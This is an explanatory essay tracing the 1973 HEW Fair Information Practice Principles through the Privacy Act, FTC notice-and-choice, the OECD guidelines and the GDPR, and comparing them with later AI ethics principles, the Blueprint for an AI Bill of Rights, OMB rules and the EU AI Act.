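# The 1973 Fair Information Practice Principles as a Model and a Warning for AI Principles

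## The 1973 report and its five principles

The Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs) began as five short rules for records about people. A US government committee wrote them in 1973 for what was then a new computing technology, and they shaped privacy law for the next fifty years. Since the late 2010s, governments, companies and other bodies have published AI principles, which are statements of values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Writers on technology law now ask whether these principles will do as well as the FIPPs or fail in the same ways.

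The Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs) come from *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report that an advisory committee delivered in July 1973 to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), which was then in charge of Social Security and federal support for state welfare programs. The report contains five rules and a plan for enforcing them. Gellman's history, *Fair Information Practices* (2025), describes the FIPPs as the policy underlying many national privacy laws and dates international agreement on them to the late 1970s.

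### Why HEW appointed a committee

In April 1965 a group of social scientists led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles recommended that the federal government build a national data center, where researchers could use data that separate agencies had collected. *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers struggled even to learn what existed. A government consultant, Edgar Dunn, backed the plan that December and argued that its real value lay in linking records from different files.

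The planners meant the data for research only, but the prospect of linking it alarmed much of the public, who pictured secret government dossiers. Congress held four hearings in 1966 and 1967. Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, quotes Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who ran the House hearings, warning that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets." The plan had been abandoned by 1970.

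The Social Security number raised a similar fear, that it would become a universal identifier, a single label for a person in every file from birth to death. When many organizations use the same number, it is easy to match one person's records across all of them. Federal agencies had been finding new uses for the Social Security number since 1937, and by 1973 it identified taxpayers, soldiers and patients in veterans' hospitals. Some states had also put it on driver's licenses.

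Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of HEW, appointed the committee in 1972. Frances Grommers, a physician at the Harvard School of Public Health, chaired it until January 1973, and Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation then led it to the end. Ware (2000) recalled that Richardson appointed the committee because he feared that government would misuse the personal information in HEW's own agencies, and because Congress had been discussing the Social Security number as a universal identifier.

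The members included two state legislators, a union official, managers of large data systems, the law professor Arthur Miller and the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. By their own account, most felt no urgency at first, but testimony from over 100 witnesses convinced them that computerized records could now affect people much more easily than people could affect the records.

One of the report's examples was the National Driver Register, a federal file of people whose licenses a state had denied or withdrawn. Because a computer search was cheap, most states began sending in every license application for matching instead of only suspicious ones. The search produced some 5,000 possible matches a day. Staff cut these to about 500, and the register's operators estimated that a quarter of those were wrong. So even though nobody had broken into the system or used it for anything but its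 stated purpose, about 125 people a day might have to prove that they had never lost a license, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant.

### The five principles

The committee proposed five principles for all systems of personal records:

1. No organization may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
2. A person must have a way to find out what a record contains about him or her and how the organization uses it.
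3. A person must have a way to stop an organization that obtained information for one purpose from using it, or making it available, for another purpose without consent.
4. A person must have a way to correct or amend a record of identifiable information about him or her.
5. An organization that creates, maintains, uses or disseminates identifiable personal records must assure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take reasonable precautions against misuse.

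The committee then spelled out the principles in detailed "safeguard requirements", so we can tell fairly precisely what they would require in a given case. For example, a county welfare agency might keep a computer file on a claimant who works part-time. The file holds her name and Social Security number, her children's names, her declared earnings, her payments and a caseworker's notes.

The ban on secret systems requires the agency to publish an annual notice giving the system's name and purpose, the number of people in it, the kinds and sources of data, every type of use, how long the agency keeps the data, and the name of the person responsible. If the agency wants to enlarge the system, for example by adding the children's school records, it must announce the plan early enough for the people affected to comment.

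If the claimant asks, the agency must tell her whether it has a file on her, show her the contents in a form she can understand, and tell her who has used them and for what, so it must log every access. Suppose the file includes a neighbor's report that she has a second job. The agency would probably like to withhold the neighbor's name, but the committee thought it should not unless a statute allows it to. The committee doubted that an organization could fairly decide about a person on evidence from sources hidden from that person.

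The claimant declared her earnings so that the agency could work out her payment. Under the third principle, the agency needs her explicit consent before it gives this information to a landlord or uses it for anything outside the system's stated purposes as she would reasonably understand them. If the data are subpoenaed, the agency only has to make sure she has been notified before it hands them over. The committee knew of a 1969 case in which a New Jersey prosecutor subpoenaed the payment histories of 14 poor families in an income-support experiment, suspecting that they had hidden the money from the county welfare department. The research contractor found no legal basis for refusing, although its contract promised strict confidentiality. The committee asked Congress for a statute to protect research data from forced disclosure, but it asked for no such protection for administrative files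 like the claimant's.

The agency must have a procedure for correcting any mistake she finds. She may also argue that an entry is incomplete or irrelevant, or that the agency no longer needs it. If they cannot agree, the agency must note her claim and include it whenever it discloses the disputed entry.

Under the fifth principle, the agency has duties even if she never asks for anything. It must keep her file accurate, complete and current enough for a fair decision about her benefits, remove outdated data from the computer, and protect the system against intruders. The committee had come across a state agency that compared the earnings welfare recipients declared with the earnings their employers reported to another state agency. According to the resulting statistical report, a substantial percentage of recipients were engaged in "apparent fraud". The committee found that the design of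 the comparison could not support that conclusion, and that few people could notice the problem because the agencies had not released properly documented data. It therefore added a requirement that any organization publishing statistics from its administrative files make the data available for independent analysis, with precautions to protect the people in them.

### Privacy as a shared decision

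The principles rested on an unusual idea of privacy. The best-known definition at the time was the legal scholar Alan Westin's, which described privacy as the claim of individuals to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about them. The committee thought this gave the individual too large a role where records are concerned. A welfare file exists because the claimant wants a payment and the agency has to justify paying it, so both have an interest in what the file contains. The committee argued that letting the organization decide alone, as most organizations did, would be just as wrong. It instead proposed "mutuality", meaning that the person in the record has a right to participate in deciding what goes into it and what happens to it afterwards.

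The five principles concern procedure, as the committee admitted. It offered no basis for deciding in advance which data an organization may record, and it doubted that general criteria for setting up a data system were feasible. It did suggest questions for planners, including whether they could achieve the same purpose without collecting the data, but only as advice. A welfare agency that openly demands a great deal of personal detail and handles it well can therefore come close to satisfying all five principles. Holt cites the historian Margaret O'Mara for the same complaint about the privacy laws that followed, which let people learn what information the government held but did not address whether it should have gathered that information at all.

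The safeguard requirements were more demanding than the principles alone suggest. Every organization had to name one person immediately responsible for each system and teach the rules to everyone who worked with it. It also had to set penalties for any employee who helped punish a colleague for reporting abuses to the authorities or the press. Systems used only for statistics and research had separate requirements, which included no general right of access, on the assumption that nobody would use these systems to make decisions about individuals.

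The committee was strictest about exemptions. Only a statute could grant one, and only where society's interest was "clearly paramount" to the individual's. The organization's convenience or efficiency was not a valid reason. The committee warned that letting organizations choose when to comply would defeat the purpose of the principles.

### A code with penalties

Later summaries tend to keep the principles and leave out the proposed legislation. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Review of the Fair Information Principles* (1997), for example, describes the committee's Code of Fair Information Practices as five clauses on openness, disclosure, secondary use, correction and security. The committee proposed the Code as legislation for all automated personal data systems, public and private, with the five principles as its foundation. Ware (1973), in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*,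 a RAND paper with the same title as the committee's report, also described the Code as one that legislation would create, with civil and criminal penalties.

The Code would define fair information practice as adherence to the safeguard requirements. Violating any requirement would be an "unfair information practice", subject to both civil and criminal penalties. Courts could issue injunctions to prevent a violation or to make an organization correct a record. Individuals would also have a private right of action, allowing them to sue over a violation themselves, alone or as a class. A successful plaintiff could recover actual damages for the loss suffered, liquidated damages (a sum fixed beforehand, so the plaintiff need not prove the size of the loss), and punitive damages, along with reasonable attorneys' fees and other costs.

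The money mattered because the committee had learned that few people had ever sued over a record under existing law. One likely reason was that the harm seldom supported a large claim, and hardly anyone can afford to fight a well-defended organization for moral satisfaction. If the welfare agency refused to show the claimant her file, she might lose no money. Liquidated damages and the recovery of fees would make even that case worth bringing, and the prospect of a class action would give the agency's managers a reason to comply before anyone sued.

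The committee planned for voluntary adoption as a stopgap. Until Congress acted, it wanted federal agencies to apply the safeguards to their own systems by administrative action, and to use formal rules to extend them to every other system under federal authority. It could only urge state governments and private organizations to follow, and it suggested that labor unions might bargain for the safeguards in employee records. For systems that federal legislation would not reach, it wanted HEW to help the states write uniform laws. Within weeks, in September 1973, Representative Goldwater introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Code of Fair Information Practices of 1973* (1973), whose opening finding repeats the committee's formulation of privacy almost word for word. Congress passed the Privacy Act of 1974 the following year.

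The committee rejected three other ways of protecting people as the main mechanism. One was a general right to privacy, in the Constitution or in a statute, which would have left the courts to work out what it meant for records. The committee reasoned that courts decide one dispute at a time, and too few disputes about records reached them for general rules to emerge. It said it would support such a right for other reasons, but that the rules for record keeping had to come from legislatures and agencies.

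The committee liked the idea of an ombudsman, an official who would investigate complaints about data systems and publicize their dangers. Some businesses and newspapers already offered a similar service to victims of computer errors. But an ombudsman steps in after the damage is done, and works best where people already have definite rights to invoke. The committee also noted that Americans were unfamiliar with the office and that some observers doubted it would suit their legal and political traditions.

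The strongest option the committee considered was an independent federal agency that would register or license every automated personal data system and make compliance a condition of operating. The committee's objections were mostly practical. There were a great many systems of different kinds, and the harm they might do depended as much on their purpose and setting as on the computer. Licensing them all would be complicated and costly and might block useful applications. The committee also doubted that so large an agency was needed or that the public would support creating one. It did not object to regulation in particular fields. It thought existing regulators of insurers, hospitals or utilities might well enforce the safeguards, much as the Federal Trade Commission already enforced the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law on credit bureaus.

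The committee believed the safeguards would require more management attention than money from organizations. Its evidence was the Social Security Administration, which already let people inspect and correct their earnings records and whose staff faced criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure. But one agency with a long history of confidentiality is weak evidence of what credit bureaus or police departments would have to spend.

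The committee had itself described a weakness of relying on lawsuits. People cannot sue over a violation they do not know about, and they often never discover that a record was behind their trouble with an institution. The annual notices and the right of access would help a claimant who suspected an error in her file, but the plan offered a claimant with no suspicions little beyond the threat of prosecution and an HEW official who would monitor the systems of the department, its grantees and its contractors. No public body would have the job of inspecting other organizations' systems.

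## How the principles entered privacy law

Within eighteen months of the HEW report, Congress had written most of the committee's principles into law, but had applied them to far fewer record keepers than the committee wanted. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later drew up a shorter list for websites. European governments adopted a longer list and set up regulators to enforce it.

### The Privacy Act of 1974

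The Privacy Act, which President Ford signed on the last day of 1974, binds federal agencies and the contractors that run record systems for them. It protects only US citizens and permanent residents. It would not cover the county welfare file in the earlier example, or the files of a bank or a private employer. Most of its duties apply only to a "system of records", a group of records from which staff retrieve information by a person's name or by an identifier such as a Social Security number. If staff search a database only by date or region, those duties don't apply, however much personal detail it holds.

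Within these limits, all five principles survived in some form. An agency must publish a notice of each system, show people their records, consider their corrections, keep the data accurate enough for fair decisions and protect it from misuse. Zang (2024), in *The Privacy Act of 1974*, also counts a limit on collection among the Act's principles. The HEW committee had declined to say which data an organization may record, but Congress told agencies to keep only what is relevant and necessary to a purpose the law gives them.

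The principle against new uses without consent ended up the weakest in the law. By default, an agency needs a person's written consent before it discloses a record, but Congress added a list of exceptions. The most flexible is the "routine use", which an agency creates by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The use must be "compatible" with the agency's purpose in collecting the record. The HEW committee had wanted exemptions to come only from statutes, but Congress let each agency draft its own.

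APDU's *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), a brief from an association of public data users, defends the exception as a "policy escape valve" for disclosures where consent won't work. It adds that the published wording controls what the agency can legally do. This constrains the agency because a plaintiff can hold it to that wording. But the agency that wants to share the data writes the wording, and few of the people in the records will see it.

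Congress also gave up on a regulator. The Senate bill, sponsored by Sam Ervin, would have created a standing privacy board with power to investigate agencies. The House bill had no such body. The December 1974 compromise replaced the board with a Privacy Protection Study Commission, which could investigate and recommend but not enforce. In 1977 the commission found that the Act had not brought the public the benefits Congress intended. Congress assigned the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's staff, to guide the agencies. According to *The Privacy Act of 1974*, an account by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the same compromise kept the House's routine use exception and guaranteed at least $1,000 to plaintiffs "entitled to recovery".

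The guaranteed minimum of $1,000 was important because the Act had no regulator and relied on lawsuits for enforcement. People can sue for "actual damages" if an agency's intentional or willful violation harms them. The minimum looked like a version of the liquidated damages the HEW committee had proposed.

The Supreme Court read it differently in *Doe v. Chao* (2004). The Department of Labor had used coal miners' Social Security numbers to identify their claims for black lung benefits, and had printed the numbers on hearing notices that went to other claimants, employers and lawyers. One miner sued under the name Buck Doe. He said the disclosure had worried him greatly, but he showed no other loss. Six of the nine justices held that he could not have the $1,000, because it goes only to people who first prove some actual damages. They relied on the order of the sentence. Congress had provided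 for actual damages just before it mentioned a person entitled to recovery, so they concluded that this person must have actual damages. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004), the three dissenters thought Doe's emotional harm was enough.

The Court did not settle whether distress could count as actual damages until *FAA v. Cooper* (2012). Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had concealed his HIV infection from the Federal Aviation Administration but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration to get disability benefits. The Social Security Administration gave his records to transportation officials looking for pilots with undisclosed illnesses. Cooper sued over the distress this caused him. By five votes to three, the Court held that actual damages means proven financial loss. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that distress is the main and often the only harm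 a privacy violation causes.

Under the two rulings, an agency can deliberately expose someone's medical file and owe nothing if the victim suffers humiliation but no expense. Zang blames the courts for clinging to an old tort-law idea of harm. Congress is also partly responsible, since it chose the words "actual damages" and has not changed them.

### The lawsuits over DOGE

The Privacy Act faced a much larger test from January 2025, when President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernize government technology. Led by Elon Musk, DOGE staff quickly sought access to personal records at one agency after another. Unions and other groups sued. Most asked for court orders to stop the access, not damages, so they had to combine the Privacy Act with the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions.

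The plaintiffs' clearest win came on October 20, 2026, in the case against the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had unlawfully given about twenty DOGE staff access to records on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal workers. Trujillo (2026), writing for the group that represents the workers, reports in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that OPM violated the Privacy Act's restriction on disclosures between agencies and its requirement to keep records secure. The government said DOGE needed the records for modernization, but Cote found that it had not explained why, when earlier modernization projects had been done without them.

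The government also argued that the case no longer mattered because OPM had new procedures and DOGE's temporary organization had ended in July. Cote disagreed. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026), she thought the timing of OPM's reforms suggested that the agency was meeting litigation deadlines, and she found that the conduct could recur. She left the remedy for later, so 21 months after the access began, the workers had a ruling that it was illegal but no final order. They want her to order the deletion of any data that DOGE staff extracted.

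In 2025, a district judge blocked DOGE's access to data at the Social Security Administration, but the Supreme Court suspended the order that June. In *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, decided by the Fourth Circuit on April 10, 2026, nine of the fifteen judges agreed that unauthorized access is an injury people can sue over, even if nobody misuses the data. Judge Toby Heytens compared it to a psychiatrist handing a patient's private journal to the office janitor, which is an intrusion on the patient even though the janitor works in the same office.

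The court nevertheless vacated the order blocking access. Heytens wrote that, on the evidence from 2025, the plaintiffs had not shown they would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order. More damaging evidence had since appeared in a January 2026 filing, in which the government admitted that a DOGE employee had signed an agreement to share Social Security data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states, according to GovExec's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). The agency still did not know how much data DOGE staff had taken or shared. The case returned to the district court, where the judge has refused to withdraw an order letting the plaintiffs gather evidence on whether DOGE defied earlier rulings, as Law360 reported in *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

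This bears out the HEW committee's worry that people can't sue over a violation they don't know about. The plaintiffs knew about the access and had lawyers, but they still learned the worst details from a correction the government filed almost a year after the suit began.

Other plaintiffs lost, or are still arguing about preliminary questions:

- In a case about three other agencies' data, a Fourth Circuit panel threw out an order against DOGE in 2025. A judge on the panel wrote that asking DOGE staff to say beforehand exactly what they needed would be "just short of clairvoyance", a remark MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quoted. The full court rejected part of the panel's reasoning in the Social Security case but declined to rehear this one, and the panel's decision took effect by May 2026, according to Mealey's in *Mandate Issued In Unions’ DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing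 Denied* (2026).
- Unions challenging access to the Treasury's payment system lost in March 2026 because they had not identified a "final agency action", which the Administrative Procedure Act requires. Bloomberg Government reported the ruling in *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026).
- A suit over data at the Labor and Health departments turns on whether DOGE staff were employees of those agencies, as Bloomberg Law explained in *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* (2026). The question matters because the Privacy Act lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their work.

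A proposed class action in Washington does seek damages. The plaintiffs, who are federal employees, say they paid for identity theft protection after learning of DOGE's access. *Class Action DOGE Data Privacy Suit Survives Dismissal Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge accepted this as a sufficient allegation of damages. The judge later refused to reconsider. Under *FAA v. Cooper*, an employee who was just as alarmed but bought nothing would have a much harder time claiming damages.

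### The FTC and notice and choice

The Privacy Act did not cover companies, which by the mid-1990s were collecting data from visitors to their websites. The FTC had no general privacy statute to apply to them. It could, however, act against "unfair" and "deceptive" trade practices, so it encouraged sites to publish privacy policies. These policies were voluntary, but if a company published one and then broke it, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception.

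In 1998 the FTC told Congress that a good policy should cover notice, choice, access, security and enforcement, five principles that it said were common to the American, Canadian and European codes it had reviewed. "Choice" meant giving people options about uses of their personal information beyond the transaction itself. The FTC called notice the most fundamental principle because people can't make an informed decision about a practice they haven't been told about. In 2000 it dropped enforcement from the list, as Cate (2006) recounts in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*.

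The FTC also surveyed more than 1,400 websites in 1998. Of the 674 commercial sites in its general sample, 92% collected personal information, 14% gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. In 2000, after two years of official encouragement, the FTC looked at a random sample of 335 sites and at 91 of the 100 busiest. In the random sample, 88% had posted at least some statement about privacy. But among sites that collected personal information, only 20% of the random sample and 42% of the busiest group at least partly followed all four remaining principles.

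In May 2000 the FTC therefore voted three to two to ask Congress for a law that would make commercial websites follow all four principles. Congress had passed such a law for children's data in 1998, but it did not pass the general one. In 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for such legislation and promised more enforcement of existing law instead. The usual result was notice and choice, under which a company could use data largely as it liked if it disclosed the use and offered people some way to refuse.

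Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, made the best-known case that this was a failure. He argues that the early principles mixed substantive rules, such as limits on how organizations may use data, with procedural ones, such as access and consent, and that regulators then kept the procedural ones. The OECD's 1980 guidelines require organizations to collect data fairly and to use them only for compatible purposes unless the person consents or the law allows more. Under the FTC's approach, by contrast, a company can list almost any use in its privacy policy, however unfair, and still comply as long as the policy is accurate.

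Much of Cate's evidence concerns how people respond to privacy notices. In 2002, about 0.3% of Yahoo's users read its privacy policy, and only 1% did during a public outcry over changes to it. A 1999 financial privacy law made banks and other firms send customers about two billion notices by July 2001, letting them opt out of some information sharing. Fewer than 5% of customers had opted out by mid-August. Muris complained that "acres of trees died to produce a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices."

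These figures show convincingly that notices don't lead most people to make a choice, but they don't show whether people were content, confused or unaware. Cate also relies on companies' estimates of what it costs to ask for consent, which are less persuasive because those companies wanted to avoid asking. In one trial, the telephone company U.S. West failed to reach 55% of the residential customers it called for permission to use their calling data. But when customers called the company and it asked at the end of the call, 72% agreed. The difficulty of getting consent evidently depended a good deal on how the company asked.

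Cate concludes that lawmakers should rely less on individual control and more on rules against specific harms. Consumer law already works this way in other fields, where a seller can't avoid a safety standard by disclosing that the product is dangerous. One objection is that Cate has shown the failure of the FTC's selection of principles, not of the principles as a whole. The HEW committee never proposed that an organization could do what it liked after giving notice, and it thought that defining privacy as individual control was one-sided. Cate partly accepts this, since he wants to "reclaim the original broader concept" of the principles. He also overstates how much the FTC removed when he writes that data quality is completely missing from its list, because the 1998 text he quotes requires data to be accurate as well as secure.

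Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the FTC's settlements with companies had built up a body of rules that went beyond requiring companies to keep their promises, including standards for data security. This weakens the charge that the American approach is purely procedural. But a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually has to obtain an order and wait for the company to violate it.

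### The OECD Guidelines and European law

European data protection law predates the HEW report. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in May 1973, two months before the committee reported. Sweden required a license from a public authority for computerized files on people, which was close to the option the HEW committee considered and rejected. Zang argues that the American congressional hearings and the ideas behind the Privacy Act stimulated early European laws. The hearings began in 1966, so they could have had some influence, but the HEW report came too late to be a source for Hesse or Sweden.

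The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, brought the two traditions together. By 1980 governments had begun restricting exports of personal data to places with weaker laws, and businesses feared that this would disrupt trade. The OECD's 1980 guidelines were meant to protect privacy and keep data moving across borders. Their eight principles cover collection, data quality, purpose, use, security, openness, individual participation and accountability.

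The OECD guidelines added to the HEW list a general limit on collection and a duty to specify the purpose of the data no later than when it is collected. They gave people who are refused access to their records a right to be told why and a way to challenge the refusal. They also made one party, the "data controller", accountable for following the other principles. The guidelines cover both governments and companies, and Cate notes that most of the dozens of privacy laws passed after 1980 claim to reflect them. But the guidelines were recommendations to governments, and a controller was accountable to an independent authority only if its own country had created one.

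The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 filled that gap. It required all of the then fifteen member states to pass national laws covering government and business. Cate identifies two enforcement principles in it: individuals must be able to pursue their rights through a court or government agency, and an independent overseer must be able to audit systems, investigate complaints and enforce sanctions. The Directive restricted exports of data to countries without adequate protection, which gave other governments a commercial reason to pass similar laws. It also gave people a right to know the logic behind some automated decisions.

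Cate calls this set of principles the high point of substantive privacy protection, but claims that in practice Europe also drifted toward notice and consent. One large financial institution told him it had no trouble obtaining consent in Europe because it printed the request above the signature line on the form for opening an account. That is a fair example of empty consent, but his evidence for a general drift is thinner, and some of it counts against his claim. He also reports that the sociologist Amitai Etzioni regularly asked European audiences whether anyone had ever requested their opt-in consent, and found one person who said yes.

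The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the Directive in May 2018. It kept most of the principles and greatly strengthened their enforcement. Each country's supervisory authority can order an organization to stop processing data, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain to the authority without hiring a lawyer. They can also sue for non-financial harm, so a European in Cooper's position could seek compensation for distress. But the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a violation that causes no damage does not entitle a person to compensation.

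The authorities used these powers to impose €5.88 billion in fines between May 2018 and January 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Ireland's authority imposed about €3.5 billion of that, including its largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers to China. Companies have appealed many of the big fines, so they have paid less than these totals.

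The main criticism is that enforcement is slow and depends too heavily on a few authorities. The authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases, and for many large American technology companies that country is Ireland. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems first complained about Facebook's data transfers in 2013, ten years before the Meta fine. The Irish authority had proposed no fine, but the other countries' authorities overruled it through their joint board. Noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, calculated that about 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

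That figure makes enforcement look weaker than it is, because many complaints are minor and an authority can often fix a problem with an order or a warning. The delays are harder to excuse. In November 2025 the EU adopted rules that set deadlines, generally 12 to 15 months, for cross-border investigations.

| | Privacy Act of 1974 | FTC principles for websites | OECD Guidelines and European law |
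|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | US federal agencies | Commercial websites | Government and business; the OECD Guidelines are not binding, the GDPR is |
| Duties | Versions of all five HEW principles, with a broad exception for routine uses | Notice, choice, access and security as recommendations; in practice, keeping published promises | The OECD's eight principles; European law adds rules on sensitive data, exports and automated decisions |
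| Enforcer | Mainly individuals in court | The FTC | Supervisory authorities, and individuals in court |
| Remedy | Court orders; damages only for proven financial loss | Settlements and orders; fines usually only for violating an order | Under the GDPR, orders, large fines, and compensation that can include distress |

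## AI principles and the rules that followed them

The FIPPs began as one list that governments revised for decades, whereas AI principles came from many organizations at once. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 documents from 37 countries, 129 of which came out between 2017 and 2019. Hardly any had legal force, so their effect depended on what governments and companies did with them.

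### How far the principles agree

The best-known survey is by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They found 84 documents with ethical guidelines for AI, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. They coded the texts and grouped the results into eleven principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47.

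Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a smaller survey in 2020, covering 36 prominent documents. They identified 47 principles and sorted them into eight themes. Six were fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability and human control, and the other two were the professional duties of the people who build AI and the promotion of human values. Fairness appeared in every document, and even the least common themes appeared in 69%.

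The largest of these surveys, *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024), considered 730 documents and kept 436. The real total is higher because the survey left out documents that were not in English or that no earlier survey or inventory had listed. It also excluded binding laws, so the 436 are nearly all recommendations and promises.

The surveys largely agree on the names of the main principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten surveys and found fairness or justice among the leading principles in nine and privacy in eight. But the surveys agree partly because they cover many of the same documents. By Gornet and colleagues' count, more than half of Fjeld's documents were also in Jobin's sample.

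There is much less agreement on what the principles require. Jobin and colleagues found that organizations calling for transparency wanted to disclose very different things, including source code, the uses of data, the limitations of a system and investments in AI. Data protection offices and nonprofits tended to propose audits, while companies preferred technical solutions. On privacy, a Chinese white paper suggested that AI could obtain more information from people than they had agreed to give, while an Indian discussion paper said people should understand the technology well enough to consent. Fjeld's team noticed this contrast, and Corrêa and colleagues repeat it.

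Jobin and colleagues also counted "remedy", "redress" and "challenge" under justice and fairness, together with words such as "diversity" and "equality". A company could therefore count as supporting fairness without offering anyone a way to contest a decision, a protection that mattered a great deal to the HEW committee.

Corrêa and colleagues also found that about 98% of the documents offered guidelines without legal obligations, while 4.5% proposed binding rules (a few did both). Companies and charities can't make law, but even among the government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Papademas and colleagues cite a less charitable explanation from an earlier survey by Thilo Hagendorff, who thought ethical guidelines signal to legislators that an industry can govern itself and needs no new laws.

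### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. The *Blueprint*'s five principles are safe and effective systems; protection from algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback. The privacy lawyer Marc Rotenberg has compared the document with the HEW report.

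Suppose the county welfare agency from the earlier example now uses an AI system to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. Under the Blueprint, it should first test the system and check whether it wrongly flags some groups more than others. It should collect only the data it needs, tell the claimant that it uses an automated system, and explain why the system flagged her. She should also be able to reach a person who can correct a mistake. But if the agency did none of this, neither she nor anyone else could use the Blueprint to compel or penalize it. A notice at the front stated that the Blueprint was non-binding and did not constitute US government policy.

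Federal agencies soon faced firmer rules. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 cited the Blueprint as one of the steps it built on, and in March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions that followed much of the Blueprint. If an agency used AI in ways that affected people's rights, it had to assess the likely impact, test the system, look for discrimination, tell people about adverse decisions and offer human review. Where practicable, it also had to let people opt out. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply or stop using the system, although they could get extensions and waivers. Like the Privacy Act, these rules did not cover the county agency.

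President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025 and issued a replacement three days later, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* reported that the White House immediately took the Blueprint off its website. The Conference Board, a business research group, concluded that the Blueprint was "likely no longer operative". The Blueprint had never had legal force, so the administration did not need to repeal it.

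OMB kept many of its rules when it replaced its memorandum in April 2025. It retained a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. People affected by a decision should still get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. OMB gave agencies a year to comply. Agencies must still publish inventories of their AI uses, which resemble the HEW committee's annual notices. OMB dropped the separate duties to look for discrimination, notify people of adverse decisions and let them opt out.

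The weakness is enforcement. An agency that neglects these practices must stop using the system unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver, and OMB oversees this process for the president. Neither memorandum set fines or let the people affected sue. A new president changed the rules within three months of taking office, without asking Congress.

The Blueprint may have had more effect on the states. *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* credits it with a "profound influence" on many state and local laws and guidelines. This claim is plausible but hard to check, because state legislators could have found the same ideas in dozens of other documents.

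### From the OECD AI Principles to the EU AI Act

The OECD adopted its five AI Principles in May 2019 and updated them in 2024. AI should benefit people and the planet; it should respect human rights, including fairness and privacy; organizations should be transparent enough about it for people to challenge its results; it should be robust, secure and safe; and the people and organizations behind it should be accountable for it. Like the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, the principles are recommendations to governments. The OECD can report on how well countries follow them, but it can't penalize anyone.

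Few other international bodies went further. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examined 13 AI documents that the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe issued between 2018 and August 2025. The EU's AI Act was the only regulation among them.

In 2019, before the EU passed the AI Act, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. Papademas and colleagues found that these closely match the principles most common in the surveys. The AI Act turned many of the requirements into legal duties for companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU, wherever the supplier is based. The duties are stricter for systems that pose more risk.

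Legislators amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, the position in December 2026 is as follows:

- **Banned uses.** The original bans, on practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus added bans from December 2, 2026, which ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes as covering non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.
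- **General-purpose models.** Since August 2025, developers of models such as GPT and Gemini have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026.
- **Transparency.** Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and users of AI have had to disclose deepfakes. Developers of systems that generate content must mark the output so that software can detect it. For systems already on the market, that duty began on December 2, 2026.
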